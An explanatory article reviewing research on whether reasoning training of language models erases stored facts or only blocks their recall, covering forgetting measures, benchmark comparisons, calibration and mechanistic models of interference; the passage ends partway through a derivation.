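# What language models lose of their stored knowledge when they are trained to reason

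## What a model knows and how reasoning training changes it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a *base model*, which can answer many factual questions from its weights (the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network) without a search engine or supplied document. The facts a model can produce this way are its *parametric knowledge*. Most developers then train the base model to follow instructions, which produces an *instruct model*. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, many have added a stage that teaches the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Reasoning training* means any training after pretraining that has this aim.

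Reasoning training has made language models much better at mathematics and programming. It relies mostly on problems whose answers a program can check, and few of those problems require facts such as who wrote a minor novel or when a bridge opened. Researchers disagree about how the training affects a model's knowledge of such facts.

### How facts enter the weights and why they may not come out

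Pretraining cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns facts as a by-product. It can predict the end of "The Eiffel Tower stands in" only if its weights favour "Paris", and it builds up many such associations over trillions of tokens. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes pretraining as the main phase in which models acquire knowledge.

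*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. Models are therefore less likely to recall a *long-tail fact*, one that appears rarely in that text. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model through pretraining and found that it gained and lost facts throughout, so some turnover is normal before reasoning training begins. Research reviewed in *The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests that models store facts in their MLP layers, the blocks that process each token position separately.

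A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked where Oasis first played, yet fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The second question reverses the order in which the model learned the fact.

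To separate storage from recall, Calderon and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and had them complete it. A fact counted as encoded if the model usually succeeded on at least one of two such tasks. It counted as known only if the model usually answered all four ordinary questions about it correctly, two in each direction. By these measures, the strongest models encoded nearly every fact but failed to recall a quarter or more of them when answering without thinking. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a model had to succeed on only one task for a fact to count as encoded but on all four questions for it to count as known.

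In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to tell right answers from wrong ones, then tested it on other questions. For 9 per cent of those questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The worry that new training destroys old knowledge is much older than language models. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, traces it to two papers, by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve the number one until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the facts that involve two. Its score on the original facts fell to 20 per cent within five rounds of the new training,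 to 1 per cent by round 10, and to zero by round 15. People also forget when new learning interferes with old, but they forget gradually.

A network can lose stored knowledge when it trains on new material because its facts share weights. Learning something new changes weights that other facts also depend on, and the training procedure fits those weights to the new material without checking whether they still fit the old. The sharing also lets a network generalise, so researchers could not simply remove it.

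Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost. It often relearned very quickly, so some trace must have survived, though later work showed that some forgetting goes deeper. French's *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* reports Hetherington's finding that prior training on a large body of similar items could nearly eliminate the interference. Language models have had prior training on an enormous scale, so partial and uneven loss is a more realistic concern for them than a collapse like the addition network's.

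Current research uses *forgetting* in a narrower, countable sense. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count every question that a model answers correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it. They count question by question because a model that loses fifty facts and gains fifty others shows no change in its average score. Guessing can distort this count. If a model guesses at random on yes-or-no questions both before and after training, about 25 per cent of its answers will change from right to wrong, so Harmon and colleagues subtract the changes expected by chance. They also caution that the remaining cases may reflect a failure to retrieve the fact rather than its loss.

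### The routes to a reasoning model

The most common way to train a reasoning model begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers collect questions with worked solutions and train the model to reproduce each solution token by token. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the body of text is much smaller and more uniform. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems itself and a reward steers it towards successful attempts. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, call this sequence the de facto standard for companies' flagship models.

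*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such pipeline in unusual detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its own base model on thousands of readable worked solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The team sampled many answers from the resulting model, kept the correct ones (about 600,000), and added about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing, translation and factual questions. It fine-tuned on the whole collection and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. Because the collection included factual questions, the model practised some recall during its reasoning training, which makes it a different case from a model that sees only mathematics and code.

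Reinforcement learning can also start directly from a base model, without worked solutions. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. It reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, repeated the approach with a trillion-parameter model. They point out that a base model rarely writes out its steps, so early training has to amplify very low-probability sequences. They combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. After the first stage, they gathered the model's shortest correct solutions, trimmed them, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result before continuing.

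The method that takes the least compute is imitation alone, usually of a stronger model. *Distillation* trains a student model on the outputs or token probabilities of a stronger teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from its R1 work, without reinforcement learning. In this form of distillation, the student learns from text that another model wrote. *On-policy* training uses text sampled from the current version of the model being trained, as reinforcement learning normally does. Distillation can also be on-policy. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) defines on-policy distillation as training in which the student writes the answer and its probability for each token is moved towards the teacher's.

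Developers in 2026 often combine all of these routes. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection trained two specialist versions of its Beam model, each with a short SFT phase followed by reinforcement learning, and then merged them through on-policy distillation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a similar combination with several specialised teachers, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists the same three methods. Experiments that isolate a single route are therefore better evidence about that route than about current models as a whole.

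### What one update of reinforcement learning does

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the worked solution with a checker. In DeepSeek's version the current model writes 16 answers to the same question. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives, say, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting). The procedure then grades each answer against its own group:

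advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, with a limit on how much any token can contribute. Right answers get more weight when they are rarer. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be about +3.9.

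When all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, none scores better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question. This is why Reflection discarded tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model being trained. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so when an answer reaches the correct result but mentions a false date along the way, training reinforces the false date too. If a wrong answer earns 0, "I don't know" also earns 0, so declining can never score better than guessing.

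Many versions add a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible outcomes. If a model (p) gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and its earlier copy (q) gave 0.5 to each, the divergence is about 0.37 using natural logarithms. If the two distributions are identical, it is zero. Swapping p and q changes the result, here to about 0.51.

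How closely the penalty holds a model to its base model depends on the training setup. Guo and colleagues gave it a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so it limited how fast the model changed more than how far it moved in total. Tang and colleagues used a frozen reference in their first stage and dropped the penalty in their second.

### Closed-book tests

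A *closed-book question* is a factual question that the model must answer without search or documents. Three sets of them recur in this field.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The question writers made the set hard by keeping a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of the questions are faulty. TriviaQA is older and easier. It came with supporting passages, which researchers leave out when they want to test parametric knowledge, as Yao and colleagues did with its 17,944 validation questions. PopQA has about 14,000 questions built from the Wikidata database, each with a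 measure of how many people look up its subject on Wikipedia, so researchers can compare a model's recall of famous and obscure subjects.

SimpleQA grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" records *abstention*, which means declining to answer, either because the model doesn't know or because the question has no answer. Incorrect answers are the usual measure of *hallucination*, a confident statement that is false or made up, but the measure is imprecise because the grader also marks heavily hedged wrong answers as incorrect.

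Counting wrong answers separately from declined ones can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model answers 40 correctly and 60 wrongly, while another answers 30 correctly and 20 wrongly and declines the other 50. The first has more correct answers, but the second is right in 60 per cent of its attempts, compared with 40 per cent for the first. Which is better depends on how serious an error is, and Wei and colleagues suggest accounting for this by subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, a model needs to be right in more than 90 per cent of its attempts to score above zero.

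### Calibration

*Calibration* is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Wei and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model to state a percentage with its answer. They also asked it the same question 100 times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer. The two measures can differ, and a training stage could affect one without the other.

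*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy across a test. It is the average gap between the two across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90 per cent confidence and six are right. Its accuracy in that group is 60 per cent, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If it also gives ten answers at 60 per cent confidence and six are right, that group's gap is zero, and the ECE over all twenty answers is 15 points.

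A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that assigns 50 per cent confidence to every answer and is right half the time has an ECE of zero. ECE also ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

### Three different losses

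Suppose a model names Oasis correctly before reasoning training and names another band afterwards. This is forgetting in the countable sense, and it has at least two possible explanations. *Erasure* means that the weights no longer hold the fact, so no rewording or surrounding passage would bring it back and the model would have to learn it again. *Loss of access* means that the weights still hold the fact but the usual question no longer brings it out. The original Wikipedia passage, a multiple-choice list or a longer stretch of thinking might then recover it. Recovering the fact shows that it survived, unless the model made a lucky guess, but failing to recover it doesn't prove erasure because nobody may have found the right prompt yet.

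A model can also become worse at judging whether it knows a fact. It might give as many correct answers as before, but begin to attach 90 per cent confidence to guesses it used to mark as doubtful, or to answer questions it used to decline. A test that reports only the percentage correct would not detect this change.

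## The view that reasoning training wears away stored facts

According to the view that reasoning training wears away stored facts, each update slightly disturbs what pretraining stored in the shared weights, and training on mathematics and code does not repair the damage. Rare facts should be lost first because they were stored least firmly. The evidence comes from comparing released reasoning models with their starting models, and from experiments that fine-tune a model while tracking facts it could already recall.

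### Reasoning models against their starting models

Developers' reports conflicted. DeepSeek reported a better SimpleQA score for R1, while OpenAI reported more hallucination from o3. Yao and colleagues tried to explain the difference by comparing reasoning models with the models they were trained from and grouping the pairs by training method.

Models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning generally made small gains. DeepSeek-V3 answered 23.8 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly, and R1, which DeepSeek built from it, answered 28.5 per cent. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone had heavy losses. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B fell from 45.4 to 15.5 per cent on TriviaQA. Some models trained by distillation alone also did badly. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63.2 to 47.2 per cent on TriviaQA after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

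Yao and colleagues also class Qwen3-14B as trained by imitation alone. Its TriviaQA score rose from 60.6 to 62.3 per cent, but its SimpleQA score fell by a third, from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. This is roughly what the erosion view predicts, since SimpleQA is the harder test.

These comparisons cannot show what caused the losses. Yao and colleagues lacked the resources to reproduce full-scale reinforcement learning, so they compared models that companies and laboratories had already released instead of training their own. Those models differ in size, pretraining text, training data and length of training as well as in training route, and any of these differences could explain the gap between R1 and MiMo.

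### What goes wrong in the answers

Yao and colleagues also identified two faults in the reasoning that led to wrong answers. In *flaw repetition*, a model restates the same mistaken thought in different words, sometimes until it runs out of space. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero (a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning alone) kept repeating one line and never gave an answer. In *think-answer mismatch*, the final answer contradicts the reasoning before it. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model concluded in its reasoning that it was Freddie Keppard, the name in the answer key, but then answered "Fred Hager".

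A separate model, Qwen3-32B, judged how often each fault appeared among the wrong answers of three reasoning models:

| Model | Route | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
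| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | Distillation only | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Both faults can occur while the fact is still in the weights. The Red Hot Peppers model had just written the expected name, and Yao and colleagues themselves describe repetition as a failure to retrieve knowledge that the model still holds. The faults are therefore some evidence against erosion. But even if no answer showed both, they would account for only 22 per cent of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on SimpleQA and 19 per cent on TriviaQA.

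Calibration differed between the routes in the same way. Yao and colleagues measured confidence on TriviaQA as the share of ten responses that gave the most common answer. They also measured how far the average weight moved from each base model to its reasoning version. The last column below gives that movement as a multiple of DeepMath-Zero's.

| Model | Route | ECE before | ECE after | Average weight change |
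|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.146 | 0.120 | about 290 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 0.114 | 0.156 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Imitation only | 0.110 | 0.183 | about 40 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | Distillation only | 0.112 | 0.127 | about 84 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount a model's weights change in training cannot by itself explain its errors. DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points of accuracy although its weights changed least, while GLM-Z1-32B, whose weights changed most, had comparatively mild hallucination. This rules out only the simplest form of the erosion view, in which the models whose weights change most lose the most facts. A small change to particular weights can still flip an answer, and an average over billions of weights does not distinguish damaging changes from harmless ones.

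They also report that classifiers reading a reasoning model's internal activations became worse at predicting whether it would answer correctly, which would suggest damage deep inside the model. The figures cannot support that conclusion, because nearly all the accuracies printed for the classifiers exactly match the models' TriviaQA scores, including 63.2 and 47.2 for the Llama pair. One accuracy, 15.5 per cent on a yes-or-no prediction, is so far below chance that reversing every prediction would raise it to 84.5 per cent. A copying error seems the most likely explanation.

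### New facts and old ones

Controlled fine-tuning experiments give the erosion view much firmer support. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), which began this line of work, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S base model on short factual questions. They first asked the model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and sorted the facts by how reliably it answered correctly. The model's top answer was always correct for *highly known* facts and only sometimes correct for *maybe known* facts. For *weakly known* facts, the top answer was never correct, but some random samples were. For *unknown* facts, neither the top answer nor any sample was correct.

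They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned those facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them its accuracy on other questions fell. The fall was close to linear:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the training examples are unknown facts, learning all of them lowers the score by about four points. Scores also fell on types of question that were not in the training data.

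In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on facts it did not know, for 50 passes through the data. Its accuracy on highly known facts ended at 55.8 per cent, compared with 95.6 per cent when they stopped training at the point of best performance on separate questions. With a natural mixture of known and unknown facts, the corresponding fall was only from 98.0 to 95.5 per cent. Stopping early avoided most of the harm because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

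Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with open models and added a cleaner control. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other highly known facts held out of the training data. Recall of the held-out facts peaked at 93 per cent in the first pass or two, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained on known facts alone, recall stayed around 95 per cent throughout.

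That control separates the effect of new facts from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The result also held in two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on less secure facts. In the small model, it dropped from about 64 to 43 per cent on maybe-known facts, which fits the expectation that weakly held facts are lost first.

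### Why learning one fact damages another

Kaplan and colleagues tried to distinguish between three explanations. First, the model might learn to answer whether or not it has stored the fact, because every training example rewards an answer. Gekhman and colleagues had favoured this explanation. Second, the model might run out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. Third, the new facts might interfere with old facts that the network represents in a similar way.

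To test these explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. With a million invented places, the name-like ones reduced recall of real places by up to 39 points, while the codes reduced it by 0 to 4 points at every scale. If the cause were a shortage of room or an indiscriminate habit of answering, both sets should have hurt recall.

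They then varied the resemblance by replacing different amounts of the invented names with code. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each set matched its representation of real cities. With 10,000 facts per set, forgetting rose with that similarity, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8 and 7.2 for partly coded names and 10.3 for fully name-like places.

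A guessing habit could also spread from one item to similar ones, so the graded result does not entirely rule out the first explanation. The changes inside the model are harder to explain as a guessing habit. The representations of real places drifted by about 11 per cent during training on places with name-like labels, but by only about 5 per cent when the labels were codes, and most of that smaller drift happened while the model was learning the question format.

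A simple mathematical model shows why resemblance should matter. Suppose the network stores a fact by linking a vector for its subject (Milan) to a vector for its answer (Italy). One training step on a new fact then changes the score of each possible answer to the old question by:

change in score = learning rate × (fit between that answer and the new fact's answer) × (overlap between the new subject and the old one)

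Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, and the push is stronger the more the two subjects' vectors overlap. Teaching it that a random code is in Greece makes an equally large update towards Greece, but the code's vector overlaps so little with Milan's that the answer for Milan barely moves. The model forgets Milan's country when the accumulated pushes outweigh Italy's lead over its nearest rival, so an answer with a narrow lead is easier to dislodge. The typical size of the accumulated pushes grows with the square root of the product of the number of new facts and the average squared overlap, so doubling the overlap does as much damage as quadrupling the number of facts. Kaplan and colleagues treat this as a guide to which facts suffer more and do not use it to predict exact losses.

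Their remedy was *self-distillation*. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then trained on the full mixture with a KL penalty for departing from the frozen copy's output probabilities. The model still learned 93 per cent of the new facts, and recall of the held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak. Penalising changes to the weights instead worked much less well. Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty too, which is one reason to expect it to preserve more knowledge than imitation does.

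Freezing part of the network also reduced forgetting when the aim was to teach a format and no new facts. When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned about 1 per cent of the unknown facts and kept 93 per cent of the held-out ones. When only the feed-forward (MLP) layers were trained, it learned the unknown facts but forgot as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. This fits the evidence that MLP layers play a large part in storing facts.

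The losses were smaller on ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca collection and tested its recall of related facts. Recall ended 2.6 points below its starting level and 7.4 points below the best level in any run. With self-distillation, recall ended 3.1 points above its starting level.

### From short answers to long reasoning

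None of these experiments trained a model to reason. Kaplan and colleagues used non-reasoning models, and in the main experiment the training data were one-line questions with one-line answers. The result applies to reasoning training only if the worked solutions contain facts that the student model does not know, and those facts resemble the ones it might lose. A proof or a sorting program contains few statements about towns, singers or awards. If interference is the main cause, training on pure mathematics should damage factual recall much less than training on a stronger model's answers about history.

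Distillation fits the mechanism better. A large teacher model stores facts that its student lacks, and its outputs can introduce those facts to the student whenever the training set includes factual material. The Llama model's 16-point fall is consistent with this, though nobody has shown that unfamiliar facts in DeepSeek's data caused it.

Knowledge loss after reinforcement learning is harder to explain as erosion. The model trains on its own text, so it receives no facts from a teacher, yet the model that lost the most knowledge in Yao and colleagues' comparison was trained this way. Some other process must have caused that loss.

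One possible cause is that training reinforces false statements the model itself generates. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models by reinforcement learning on factual questions and inspected the reasoning behind their rewarded answers. Between 25 and 55 per cent of the sentences, depending on the model and dataset, contained a false statement. Rewarding the answers also reinforced those statements. The researchers turned each one into a multiple-choice question and tracked how often later versions of the model chose the falsehood. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for false statements from questions outside the training set.

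A model that wrote a falsehood, corrected itself and then answered correctly memorised the falsehood about as strongly as one that never corrected it. This memorisation was strongest on the hardest questions, where few answers are right and each right one gets a larger advantage. A KL penalty with DeepSeek's weight of 0.001 reduced it by only about half a point.

Reinforcement learning can corrupt what a model knows in this way, but that is not the same as losing true facts. The test measures how strongly the model favors a falsehood and does not show whether its recall of the right answer has weakened. Over two passes of training, accuracy on TriviaQA questions outside the training set rose by an average of 3.22 points. Atmakuru and Goyal also trained on factual questions, where models often make false statements about the world and can be rewarded for them if the final answer is correct.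 Training on mathematics gives fewer opportunities for this to happen.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* proposes instead that features of reinforcement learning itself increase hallucination. Its theoretical analysis points to noisy updates, randomness in the model's outputs, and bad solutions in which training can get stuck. If that is right, a model could start giving more false answers without losing any stored facts.

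### One family of models, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI published scores from successive stages of training for its open models in *Olmo 3* (2025), which avoids one weakness of comparing unrelated models. After SFT, the developers used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, and then reinforcement learning. These are the percentages correct on PopQA, the test with many obscure subjects:

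| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | – |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | – |

Reinforcement learning lowered the score in all three cases, by 5.1, 1.0 and 6.6 points. Scores on this test typically vary by about 0.16 points between repeated runs, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance in the evaluation. This is probably the best direct evidence that a stage of reasoning training can reduce recall of obscure facts in a full-scale pipeline.

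The pattern fits gradual erosion less well. The 32B model lost 5.1 points over the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning and only one more when training continued to 2,300 steps, although its scores in mathematics and instruction-following kept improving. Erosion with each update should have caused a larger loss over those later steps. The Instruct model fell the most. Its SFT started from the Think model's SFT version, which had already learned from long reasoning, but its reinforcement learning used easier problems and was designed to avoid very long outputs. Something in the reinforcement learning other than practice at long reasoning may therefore be responsible.

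The rise after DPO also counts somewhat against the erosion view. Each model gained about four points from training on pairs of responses, which is unlikely to have taught it hundreds of obscure facts. Many of those facts were probably already in the weights and became easier to retrieve. The later fall could mean that they became harder to retrieve again, or that the models became more likely to decline to answer. Because these scores are averages, only a count of individual questions could show whether reinforcement learning removed the answers that DPO had added.

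Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the forgetting in their own experiment may likewise reflect damaged recall instead of lost facts. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Fine-tuning on a specialist subject cut a model's TriviaQA score from 65.0 to 44.0 per cent, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge stayed level or rose slightly. But those tests cover different facts, so they cannot show that the model still stored the answers it stopped giving on TriviaQA.

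*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) suggests that firmly held facts are fairly safe. It compared the reasoning version of Ministral-3-8B with a student fine-tuned from the base model, and sorted 1,000 questions by how hard the answer was to retrieve from each model. The reasoning version recalled the right answer 70.0 per cent of the time and the student 72.9 per cent. Of the 582 questions that were easy for the student, 73 were of medium difficulty for the reasoning version and only three were hard. Most of the difference between the two was therefore in answers that were already less than secure. But both models had further training, so the comparison would miss any fact that both had lost.

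## The view that the facts remain but can no longer be reached

On a rival view, most forgetting is a loss of access to facts the model still stores, because further training mainly changes how the model responds to a question. If so, a small change to the prompt or the weights should bring back many lost answers without retraining the model on them. Researchers have confirmed this prediction several times, but mostly in models trained on new tasks or facts, and seldom in models trained to reason.

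### From task inference to spurious forgetting

An influential version of this idea comes from *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024), which proposes that a model infers from the prompt which task it faces and then applies the matching ability. Fine-tuning biases that inference towards the tasks in the new data, so the model retains its old ability but applies the new one to prompts that call for the old one.

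A prompt that looks nothing like the fine-tuning data should avoid the bias. *TuCo* (2025) recounts that translating prompts into languages the fine-tuning data probably lacked restored in-context learning, a lost ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The translated prompts also led models to produce more harmful text, another trait of models before fine-tuning.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, objected that the hypothesis rested on synthetic data and small networks. They trained larger models on one language task after another and collected examples that each model had forgotten. They then used an automatic search to look for a meaningless string of characters that would restore the right answer when added to the instruction, and found one for more than 90 per cent of the examples.

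That figure probably overstates how much survived. The search aimed directly at the right answer, or at the opening of a correct line of reasoning, and such a search can push a model towards many different outputs. One of the tasks has only three possible answers. The tasks also tested skills, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model can work out these answers from the prompt, whereas it has to recall a fact such as a person's birthplace.

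Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested facts and gave the phenomenon a formal definition. Suppose a model learns dataset A and then dataset B. Its forgetting of A is *spurious* if two conditions hold:

- Its error on questions about A rises sharply after it trains on B.
- Further training on a third dataset, which shares no facts with A or B, returns that error to its earlier level.

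The third dataset contains none of the lost facts, so the model cannot have relearned them. Taken literally, the definition requires complete recovery, but recovery in the experiments was only nearly complete.

Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a degree subject, an employer and a place of work. They trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 of them and taught it to answer questions about these people. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had not been trained on before. Within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10.

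To see what remained, the researchers took copies of the model at different points in the new training, fine-tuned each for one pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent for copies from early in the training and to 96 per cent for the final model, which had answered only 11 per cent correctly without this step. Fine-tuning therefore recovered about 85 points of the loss and left about four unrecovered, although the published curves use slightly different measures of accuracy.

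Preventing the loss was harder than reversing it. Freezing the model's lowest layers during the new training raised final accuracy from 11 to 44 per cent, and mixing in a fifth of the old data raised it to 77 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the loss to disrupted *task alignment*, the link between a type of question and the knowledge that answers it. Especially in the lower layers, the first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the original question training had, while later steps changed them in nearly perpendicular directions. They concluded that the early steps undo the alignment. It is still puzzling that the model stopped answering, because the questions about the new people had the same wording as the old ones, which rules out a change of format as the cause.

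### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation based on the answers instead of the questions. They too invented people. Each attribute, such as a birthplace, had between 127 and 221 possible answers, which they split at random into two halves, here called red and blue. They trained a small Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 2,000 people with red answers and 2,000 with blue ones until it recalled every fact. They then trained it only on 500 new people, all with blue answers.

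Recall of the old blue facts barely changed at first. Recall of the red facts collapsed to 53 per cent by step 30, when the model had learned only about a quarter to a third of the new facts. It then recovered to 93 per cent, although no red facts reappeared in training, and later fell slowly to 75 per cent. When the new people had answers from both halves, recall did not collapse and had fallen only to 94 per cent after 1,000 steps.

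The recovery makes this unusually clear evidence, because the red facts could return without practice only if the weights still held them when recall was lowest. In a version of the network without MLP layers, recall fell further, to 12 per cent, but for 86 per cent of the red facts the network still ranked the right answer above every other red answer. It had not confused the red cities with one another, but had ranked the blue answers above all of them.

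### Why the facts disappear and come back

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues reduced the problem to an *associative memory*, a two-layer network that links each key (the subject and the attribute in question) to a value (the answer). The full pattern appeared only when the keys resembled each other, the new answers fell in one region, and the network normalised its internal states. They defined each fact's key as:

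key = √α × (part common to all facts) + √(1 − α) × (part unique to this fact)

Both parts are vectors of length one, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how similar the keys are. Questions about birthplaces share most of their wording, so their keys are similar. The unique parts point in unrelated directions, so the overlap between any two keys is close to α. In the main simulations α was 0.5, so each correction to a new fact moves the internal state of every old fact about half as far as it moves the internal state of the new one.

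The first layer turns a key into this internal state, called the *hidden state*, and the second layer reads an answer from it. Training on the new facts moves an old fact's hidden state as follows:

velocity of old state = − average over new facts of (key overlap × error)

≈ − α × (average error of the new facts)

The error is the direction in which moving the new fact's own state would make its answer worse, and the minus sign reverses it. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for interference also depends on overlap. Pushes from different new facts largely cancel if their directions are unrelated, but if they share a direction, they add up and move every old state the same way.

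The corrections share a direction here because every new answer is blue. The model starts by spreading its guesses over red and blue answers, so each correction pushes it towards blue. The corrections differ in which blue answer they favour, but those differences mostly cancel in the average. All the old hidden states therefore move towards blue, which Palit and colleagues call the *common shift*. This shift hardly changes how the old states differ from one another, so the information that distinguishes one red fact from another survives.

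Normalisation first deepens the collapse and later reverses it. As in Transformers, it rescales each hidden state to a fixed length before the state enters the second layer. Suppose a state consists only of the part that identifies its fact, which has length 3. If the common shift adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it, the total length becomes 5, and rescaling leaves the identifying part at three-fifths of the strength it would have without the shift.

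Early in training, weakening the identifying parts helps the model with the new facts, because those parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the same weakening gets in the way of right answers, so training withdraws the shift. The old states move back with it, and the red facts become readable again. If s is the length of the common shift, then:

rate of change of s = α√d × σ × (σ × S − s × I) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

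Here d is the number of dimensions in a hidden state, and σ is the length of the identifying part. S measures how much the common direction favours the new facts' right answers over the model's current guesses, and I measures the same for the identifying parts. Everything outside the first bracket is positive, so the sign of that bracket determines whether the shift grows or shrinks.

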